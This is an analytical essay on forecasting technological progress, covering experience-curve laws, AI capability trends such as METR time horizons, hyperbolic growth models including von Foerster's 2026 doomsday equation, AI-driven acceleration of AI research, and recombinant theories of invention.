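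Béla Nagy and colleagues compared the laws in 2013 using data on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data available at some past date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly, by about 2.5% for each year of the forecast. The logarithmic error itself therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon, so a forecast twice as far ahead has about four times the error. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law overshot, the other usually overshot by a similar amount.

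J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wide a forecast's range should be in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which moves by an average amount each year plus an unpredictable shock. The forecaster has to estimate the average from *m* past years. In its simplest form, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is:

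squared error = s² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here *s* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term, *τ*, comes from the accumulation of future shocks. The second, *τ*²/*m*, comes from error in the estimated trend, which compounds every year. With ten years of data and shocks of about 10%, the typical error is a factor of 1.3 after five years, 1.6 after ten and 2.2 after twenty. If the cost had been falling by 10% a year, the central forecast for year twenty would be 12% of today's cost, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the actual figure would be between 6% and 26%. Farmer and Lafond checked the method against the histories of 53 technologies. Once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors grew about as predicted.

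The two terms are equal when *τ* equals *m*. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, the main danger is that the forecaster has the wrong trend.

This is good evidence that technological progress can be forecast, within limits, but weak evidence for *acceleration*, because both laws describe progress at a steady percentage rate as long as production grows steadily. The sample includes only technologies that lasted long enough for someone to keep records. The forecasts also concern cost, not how people will use the technologies.

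### Three measures of progress in AI

AI forecasters watch training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, more closely than any other input. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that training compute for the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Developers now publish little about it. One outside guess for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, is about 10^27 operations, roughly in line with the earlier trend. If the guess is right, the recent speed-up in capabilities did not come from faster growth in training compute.

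Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, clearly shows the speed-up. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. It also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and growth of 14 points a year from there gives about 165 by September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1.

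METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human completion time. The model's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, not how long the model can keep working. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

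In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 196 days over the whole period, with a faster pace since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest figure is 3.6 months and that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 each year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

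A working year is roughly 50 times a working week, so the horizon needs 5.6 more doublings to reach it. Counting from November 2026, that would happen in mid-2028 on the fast trend and in late 2029 on the slow one. Ajeya Cotra faced the same choice between trends in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). By November the horizon was about 40 hours, so the recent trend had been the better guide.

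The fast trend may not remain the better guide. It is less than three years old, and Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests that beyond about three years ahead, uncertainty about the trend itself will outweigh all other uncertainty, though their work on costs applies only loosely here. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to early data and testing it on later data. Three of four measures showed acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several faster-growing curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. METR has rejected logistic fits for a related reason. The horizon shows no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only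 the early part of an S-curve, tiny changes in them move the estimated ceiling enormously.

### What the AI curves measure

The index and the time horizon describe much the same progress, but the index rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially because their units differ. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before comparing it with the other measures, which turns the exponential into a straight line. A point on the index does not represent a fixed quantity, so the shape of its curve says little about whether AI is improving exponentially. A bend that appears at about the same time in several measures is harder to attribute to the choice of units.

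Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Errors in the human completion times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for such errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

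A more serious problem is that the three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can use those checks to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A fourth measure, which gives models no outside tools and only five tries at writing working code, showed no acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added some tasks that call for judgment. In one of these tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

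Models also perform worse in ordinary work than the curves suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

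A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its performance on benchmarks, it would trail by a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, but if the slower growth continues, METR's curve will be a poor guide to when AI can do most cognitive work, even if it predicts the next benchmark result well.

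### Growth that feeds itself

All these curves come from fitting a line to data. Bolder forecasts start from a mechanism in which progress speeds up further progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil called his version the *law of accelerating returns*. In a 2001 essay he argued that each generation of technology provides better tools for building the next, so that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. His main evidence was the amount of computation that a thousand dollars could buy since 1900, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to chips. Such growth is faster than exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's evidence for computing is impressive, but his extension of the law to technology in general is much weaker. Airliners, for example, became much faster until the jets of the late 1950s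 but have hardly gained any speed since, despite far better design tools.

The economist Michael Kremer gave self-reinforcing growth a firmer basis in 1993. He assumed that each person has some small chance of coming up with a useful idea and that everyone can use an idea once it exists. A population twice as large then produces ideas twice as fast. Kremer combined this with the view of Thomas Malthus that, for most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. If technology grows at a rate proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, then population also grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

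growth rate of P = c × P, so dP/dt = c × P²

This is the hyperbolic equation. Kremer found that the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in line with its size for most of the past million years. He also cited a natural experiment that began about 12,000 years ago, when melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. By 1500 the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Kremer's model predicts this ranking, but four regions are a tiny sample, and they differed in many other ways, including their crops and animals.

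In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson read similar data differently, describing the world economy as a series of exponential phases with sudden changes between them. He estimated that output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every six years in the industrial era. Each phase grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another phase might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days or weeks. The evidence is weak because the pattern rests on only two transitions.

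In 2020, David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to twelve thousand years of estimated world output. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast, and noted that recent growth had been slower than the model predicted. The ancient figures behind all these models are also rough. Scholars have often filled the gaps between a few informed guesses by assuming smooth growth, so a smooth curve will fit them well.

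### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

On 4 November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a model of this kind in the journal *Science*. It predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has already arrived.

They began with animals. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows and the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and join forces against nature. Each additional person could then make life easier for the others, and the growth rate would rise with population. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained this formula:

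population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, and its doubling time is always about half the time remaining before the predicted date. It typically came within about 7% of the historical estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about thirty years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Von Foerster's team also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years.

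The exact day was a joke. As the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The formula itself was a serious piece of work, and for decades it did well:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
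|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. World population growth had diverged from it much earlier. Growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, whereas under the formula it should have kept rising, to 2.7% by 1990. The formula's totals stayed close to the real population for another two decades only because the real population had started slightly above the curve and took time to fall below it.

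According to Cohen, von Foerster's forecast failed because it did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. In Kremer's version of the loop, more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last step stopped holding as countries grew richer, because parents had smaller families and the extra output raised incomes instead. Population growth slowed even though the world had not run out of food, land or ideas.

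The error would not have surprised von Foerster, since Time reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in the infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that his real interest was in how a society might regulate itself, and von Foerster's paper did propose a control mechanism for keeping population steady. It is therefore unfair to treat him as a failed prophet, but his curve is still a warning to anyone who extends one today. It had a sensible mechanism, a close fit to nineteen centuries of data and thirty years of successful prediction, yet by 2025 it was too high by a factor of twelve. A forecaster could have noticed the problem in birth rates in the 1970s, before it appeared in total population in the 1990s.

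### AI as a replacement for the missing people

Advanced AI might restore the broken link between a society's wealth and its number of researchers. If AI can do research, a richer society can get more researchers by buying computers instead of having more children. *1960*, a blog post by Alexander (2019), describes this as converting money into researchers. The loop would then run from ideas to output to computers and back to ideas.

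The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled how AI could affect economic growth in a paper first circulated in 2017. In their models, new ideas depend on existing ideas and on research effort. If machines can take over every research task, effort is no longer limited by the number of people. Growth can then accelerate without limit and, under some conditions, reach infinity in finite time. If people must still do some essential tasks, AI may merely keep growth steady.

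The fastest form of the loop might need no extra computers, because AI systems could write better AI software, which would make them better researchers on the same chips. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, uses *r* for the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose that the first doubling takes twelve months and that better software speeds up research in proportion. If *r* is 2, the next doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings, including the first, would fit into about 41 months. If *r* is 0.7, the next two doublings take about 16 and 22 months.

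In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that *r* would be about 1.2 when AI research becomes fully automated, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60% chance that automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. The central estimate is just above the threshold, but the range extends well below it, so the main question remains open.

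Better evidence came in November 2026, after METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

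Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The assessment is still the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research.

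A doubling of speed could be a single step up to a faster but steady pace rather than the start of runaway growth. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers these possibilities separately and examines each link in the loop, which is how a forecaster could have caught von Foerster's error early. More capable models have supplied far more research labour than he expected. That labour has produced more overall research progress than he expected, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Research effort also seems to yield slightly larger gains in capability than he had thought. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but he has raised his estimate of the chance of runaway growth only moderately and writes that it "could go either way". Even without runaway growth, he expects full automation to make AI progress two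 to three times as fast.

### What could slow the loop

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping Moore's law going required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Steady exponential progress in chips therefore depended on a research workforce that was also growing exponentially. They estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years.

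Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can support either side of the debate over explosive growth, though it is often cited as a decisive objection. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density. Davidson calls this ratio *r*. For the economy as a whole, each doubling of effort came with about a third of a doubling in productivity, so *r* was far below 1. A feedback loop in AI software could accelerate if the software resembles chips, but will die out if it resembles the rest of the economy. Fast progress in AI so far makes the comparison with chips more plausible, but nobody has decades of data on AI software to settle the question.

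Tasks that AI cannot do are a bigger obstacle. If AI makes 90% of a researcher's work a hundred times faster and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about nine times faster. If AI can speed up only half the work, the whole job goes less than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes at that half. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude more generally that growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The useless evaluations in METR's November tests suggest that choosing what to investigate may be one such task.

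Davidson replies that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace without its computing power growing any faster, and that this rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck. He is right if the doubling is real. If the true figure is closer to METR's lower estimates, 1.1 or 1.4, his argument is much weaker. Even if the doubling is real, compute could still become a bottleneck at three or four times the old pace.

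Physical limits apply to any version of the loop that needs more hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the power needed for the largest training runs was doubling every year. Nine more doublings would take a one-gigawatt run past the combined average output of all power stations in the United States. So that trend must slow within about a decade, unless chip efficiency improves much faster or the economy grows explosively first. A loop that improves only software avoids this limit for a while, though researchers may need larger experiments to discover the next improvement.

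The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in economic data, in a study first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He reasoned that such growth would require information technology to substitute readily for labour and other inputs. If that were happening, productivity growth would be speeding up, capital would be taking a rising share of national income, and computers and software would be making up a rising share of capital. The shares were moving in the predicted direction, but slowly. Productivity growth was not speeding up, and most of his other tests also came out negative. He concluded that an economic singularity was not near. His data end before companies began using language models widely, so they do not show what AI is doing now. His tests also would not give early warning of a feedback loop confined to AI laboratories, because an acceleration there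 could go on for some time before it affected national accounts.

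## How technologies combine and open new fields

A growth curve can show how fast a technology is improving, but not what people will make with it. The argument that AI will bring surprises therefore also relies on the premises that technologies converge and that their combinations open fields nobody planned.

### Convergence, from milling machines to NBIC

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg introduced the idea of technological convergence in 1963, in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*. In 1820 the United States had no separate machine-tool industry, and textile mills and armouries built their own machines. Over the following decades specialist firms took over this work. Makers of muskets, sewing machines and bicycles all had to drill, mill and grind metal into precise shapes, and they faced the same problems with friction, heat and gearing. A toolmaker who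 solved a problem for one industry could therefore sell the solution to the others.

During the Civil War, workers at a musket factory in Providence were filing the spiral grooves of their twist drills by hand. Joseph Brown, of the toolmaker Brown & Sharpe, built a milling machine to cut the grooves. It could also cut many other shapes, including gears, and manufacturers that didn't make muskets soon began buying it.

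Rosenberg uses "convergence" to mean that unrelated industries share a supplier, which applies what it learns in one industry to the next. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT...*, applies the same analysis to computing.

In 2002 the word "convergence" took on a much grander meaning. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, the report of a workshop held the previous December. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) were merging, because researchers in all four were learning to work with the same tiny building blocks of matter. In *Progressive Convergence*, published in a later volume, they described this unification as "rapidly taking place today". The 2002 report listed twenty benefits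 to expect within ten to twenty years, or by 2022 at the latest.

| Expected benefit | Position in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Fast links between brains and machines transform factory work and control cars | Experimental implants in a small number of patients |
| Comfortable wearable sensors inform people about their health and surroundings | Common for heart rate and movement, rare for pollutants |
| People cooperate across barriers of language and distance | Free machine translation and video calls in everyday use |
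| Efficient rockets, and robots that build bases on other worlds | Reusable rockets, but no bases |

The record is mixed, and the successes came mostly from information technology, which was already improving quickly without a merger of the four fields. The best example of combining nanotechnology and biotechnology is probably the mRNA vaccine of 2020, in which tiny fatty particles carry genetic instructions into cells. None of the twenty benefits was that specific. The report also called for a "Human Cognome Project" to map the workings of the mind. The machines that now do a great deal of cognitive work came instead from training neural networks on huge quantities of text, which required no such map. Roco and Bainbridge were right that these fields would produce large advances, but their forecast was little help in identifying which advances those would be.

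### How a combination becomes a part

The economist Brian Arthur, who modelled how early buyers can lock in a technology, later offered a general account of where technologies come from. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009) he described every technology as a combination of parts that are themselves technologies. The process has three steps:

1. People have a stock of working parts.
2. Somebody combines some of them to do a new job.
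3. If the combination works, it joins the stock, and others can use it without knowing how it works inside.

The laser, for example, required highly reflective cavities, very pure materials for amplifying light, and a supply of light at particular wavelengths, according to *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014). It then became a component in fibre-optic cables, barcode scanners and eye surgery. Arthur added that the stock of technologies also grows when people learn to use a newly discovered natural phenomenon. They did this with X-rays, which recombination alone would never have produced.

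Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in a 2006 computer simulation. It started with one simple logic circuit, wired copies together at random, and kept any result that met an item on a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. Later attempts could use each success as a part. The simulation eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. There are about 10^177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so blind search would never have found it. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits no longer appeared, because the search had no intermediate circuits to build on.

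The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for the set of things that people can make in one step from what already exists. Each new thing they make brings others within reach. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, give online video as an example of an idea that was once outside the adjacent possible. People could easily think of it, but an early modem carried only 14,400 bits a second, so a ten-megabyte clip would have taken over an hour and a half to arrive.

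### More combinations than anyone can test

The number of possible combinations rises far faster than the number of parts. With *n* parts:

pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

subsets of any size = 2^n

Doubling the number of parts from ten to twenty roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190, but multiplies the number of subsets by 1,024, from 1,024 to 1,048,576. The subsets include the empty one and each part on its own, so ten parts give 1,013 combinations of two or more.

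In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman took this argument further than people who expect AI to bring an explosion of invention often do. If researchers start with ten ideas, test every untried pair in each round, and find that one pair in five yields a useful new idea, the stock of ideas grows from 10 to 19, 44, 201 and then about 4,000. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, as in hyperbolic growth.

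If researchers can test only 100 pairs in a round, the stock of ideas grows from 10 to 19, 39, 59 and 79. After the first round it gains twenty ideas each time, no matter how many pairs remain untested. If testing capacity grows by 3% a year, the yearly number of new ideas will also grow by 3%. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating ideas than in turning an abundance of potential ideas into something usable. In his model, the long-run growth rate depends on the share of its income a society devotes to that work.

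In drug development, possible combinations are plentiful, but finding the useful ones is a bottleneck. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of the new drugs recombined groups that earlier drugs had used, and only 13% introduced a new group. Companies can screen millions of molecules in search of a drug, but only a few survive the discovery stage, which comes before any clinical trial.

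Most combinations are worthless, though some, such as the laser, prove valuable. Untried combinations are riskier than familiar ones. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes Lee Fleming's 2001 study of patents, which found that new combinations received fewer later citations on average, but that their citation counts varied more. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg also found it unsurprising that innovating firms have often failed.

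### A regular rate with unforeseeable content

Kauffman's idea was hard to test until Tria and colleagues turned it into a model. They adapted a classic device from probability theory, an urn full of coloured balls, to represent the space of possibilities. Each colour stands for an idea, song, word or invention, and each draw stands for somebody using it. After every draw, the ball goes back with *ρ* extra copies, so popular things become more popular. If the colour has never come up before, *ν* + 1 balls of entirely new colours go in as well, so every novelty enlarges the space of possibilities.

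The number of different colours drawn, *D*, depends on which effect is stronger. After a large number of draws, *N*:

- if *ν* is less than *ρ*, *D* grows in proportion to *N*^(*ν*/*ρ*)
- if *ν* is greater than *ρ*, *D* grows in proportion to *N*

With *ν* = 1 and *ρ* = 2, a hundred times as many draws produce only ten times as many colours. Novelties keep appearing, but they become rarer. Even though each novelty in the urn opens the way to more, the rate of novelty per draw falls or, at best, stays constant. This matters for the common AI argument that invention must accelerate if each invention opens the way to several more. Acceleration has to come from something else, such as more people drawing.

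Tria and colleagues compared the model with Wikipedia edits, online tags, words in texts and songs played on a music site. In all four, novelties became rarer roughly as the first formula predicts. They also clustered, and the clustering weakened when the researchers shuffled the order of events, as expected if one novelty triggers the next. Simpler urn models fit the data less well. In an older version where new colours appear but never trigger others, the number of novelties grows only logarithmically, according to *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017). *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) reports that exploring a fixed space, however large, does not reproduce the observed patterns either. But none of the four datasets concerns inventions, and a song counted as new the first time a given listener played it. Tria and colleagues offer the extension to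 technology as speculation.

Patents provide more direct evidence. The US Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new, and Youn and colleagues followed these codes from 1790 to 2010. About 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, a share that hardly changed in almost two centuries. But new codes became much rarer after about 1870, so inventors have mostly been combining existing technologies. Part of that slowdown may arise because examiners apply new codes to older patents retroactively, so the newest technologies may not have codes yet.

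Inventors are unlikely to run out of combinations. The roughly 161,000 patent codes allow about 13 billion pairs, over a thousand times the number of US patents granted by 2010. Inventors return to some combinations far more often than they would if they searched at random. About half of recent patents with more than one code combine codes from a single broad class, up from roughly 30% in the decades after the Second World War.

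A forecaster in 1900 who knew the 60% figure could have predicted how many of the next million patents would contain a new combination, but could not have described the laser, because some of its parts did not exist yet. Similarly, the urn's formula gives the growth in the number of colours but not which colours will appear, because most of them are not in the urn at the start. The usefulness of a combination also depends on parts that other people have yet to invent. The laser, for example, needed very clear glass fibre before it could carry telephone calls across an ocean.

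Two histories that follow the same law can differ by a large percentage in how much novelty they contain, however long they run. If novelties arrived independently, fluctuations would largely cancel out, and an average of 10,000 novelties would have a typical deviation of about 100, or 1%. When novelties trigger one another, the fluctuations do not cancel out. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) reports that when *ν* is less than *ρ*, the deviation grows in proportion to the average, which is close to the pattern in real data.

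### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

Some technologies are useful in far more combinations than others. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a *general-purpose technology* by three features: people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors are their standard examples. They also argued that makers improve the technology faster if users are inventing things to do with it, and users invent more if they expect it to improve, so each side may delay progress by waiting for the other.

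AI clearly meets the second condition, and there is good evidence that it meets the third, at least in science. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites several economists who describe AI as an invention in the methods of inventing. DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the clearest case, since biologists use its predictions to choose and design experiments.

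On the first condition, AI has spread widely but not always deeply. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Between 1980 and 2025, the share that used AI rose about elevenfold in geology and 52-fold in biology, though AI papers made up only 0.75% of all the papers examined. In Epoch AI's November trial, the best models still failed to do ordinary office work to an employee's standard. AI probably already qualifies as a general-purpose technology, and it almost certainly will if it keeps improving at roughly its present rate.

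The label "general-purpose technology" justifies expecting many further inventions across many industries, probably over decades, but it does not identify them. It is also much easier to apply in hindsight. In the 2000s, many people expected nanotechnology to become the next general-purpose technology, but so far it has remained a collection of useful specialities.

### Has science become less disruptive?

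If combinations multiply so quickly, breakthroughs might be expected to multiply too. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, reported the opposite. They used the CD index, which measures whether later researchers still cite the work that a paper was built on:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. If *F* is 50, *B* is 20 and *R* is 30, the index is 0.3. A score of 1 means the paper completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means it only reinforced them. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

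Across 25 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Patents showed a similar decline from 1980 onward. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed almost constant while total output grew enormously.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues in Belgium pointed out that if a database has lost a paper's reference list, *B* and *R* are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. They found 972,161 papers with this score in the original data, which a software bug had hidden from the published charts. They looked up 100 papers that another database listed as having no references and a score of 1, and found that 93 did have references. Such errors are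 more common among older papers. When the team removed the affected entries, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents.

*Nature* published their criticism on 12 August 2026, together with a reply. Park, Leahey and Funk objected in a preprint of that reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), that a fifth of their critics' sample, including *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, was not research. They also applied the critics' statistical correction to the original data and still found a fall of 0.082 in the average disruptiveness score of papers, about the difference in score between an ordinary paper and a Nobel-winning one.

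Both sides can be largely right. A fall of 0.082 is real and worth explaining, but it is less than a quarter of the original drop in the physical sciences. The critics have also softened their claim. The title of their preprint called the errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while the *Nature* version says they "can partially drive" it, according to VUB, the lead author's university.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue separately that the index falls automatically as research output grows. When authors publish more papers with longer reference lists, a later paper is more likely to cite one of a given paper's references, whether or not science has changed. The Economist reports that after adjusting for this, the team thought disruptiveness might even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

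In reply, defenders can point to studies that do not use citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline, including some based on the wording of patents or on how often new firms displace old ones. The three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on this one, and many of the studies use the disputed index, so the 105 are not independent confirmations. Among the exceptions, one study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, though another found that AI patents became less disruptive up to 2020.

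On this evidence, average disruptiveness has probably declined modestly, and a collapse is unlikely. The number of highly disruptive works has stayed nearly constant, which is more useful for forecasting, although missing references could distort that count too. If the count is roughly right, decades of growth in research have sustained the supply of breakthroughs without increasing it much. That fits Weitzman's bottleneck and the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and it is hard to reconcile with an automatic explosion of new fields.

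### Does AI widen the search for ideas?

AI could change this pattern by finding combinations that people overlook. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) argues that it will, because a model trained on many fields can link ideas from specialists who never read each other's work, even if it also makes people's ideas more alike.

So far, researchers who use AI have tended to cluster around the same topics. Hao and colleagues compared equal-sized samples of papers and found that those using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, but their papers led to less follow-on exchange between researchers. The most likely cause of the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards well-studied problems. The difference in range is small. Most of the papers predate language models,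 and the results for language models are preliminary.

AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hill and Stein found in 2026 that basic research grew faster on proteins whose structure had been unknown than on those whose structure was already known. Here AI supplied missing data instead of relying on data others had already collected, so whether AI narrows research may depend on what the particular tool does.

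Language models show a similar tension when they produce the ideas themselves. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that their ideas for new products were better on average than people's but more alike. A company choosing one product from a hundred proposals cares about the best idea, not the average. Suppose the quality of human ideas follows a bell curve, and AI ideas are half a standard deviation better on average but vary 30% less. Out of a hundred ideas from each, the best human idea will typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, and the best AI idea only about 2.3. But a model can easily produce ten thousand ideas, and the best of those would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the human average, provided somebody can identify it.

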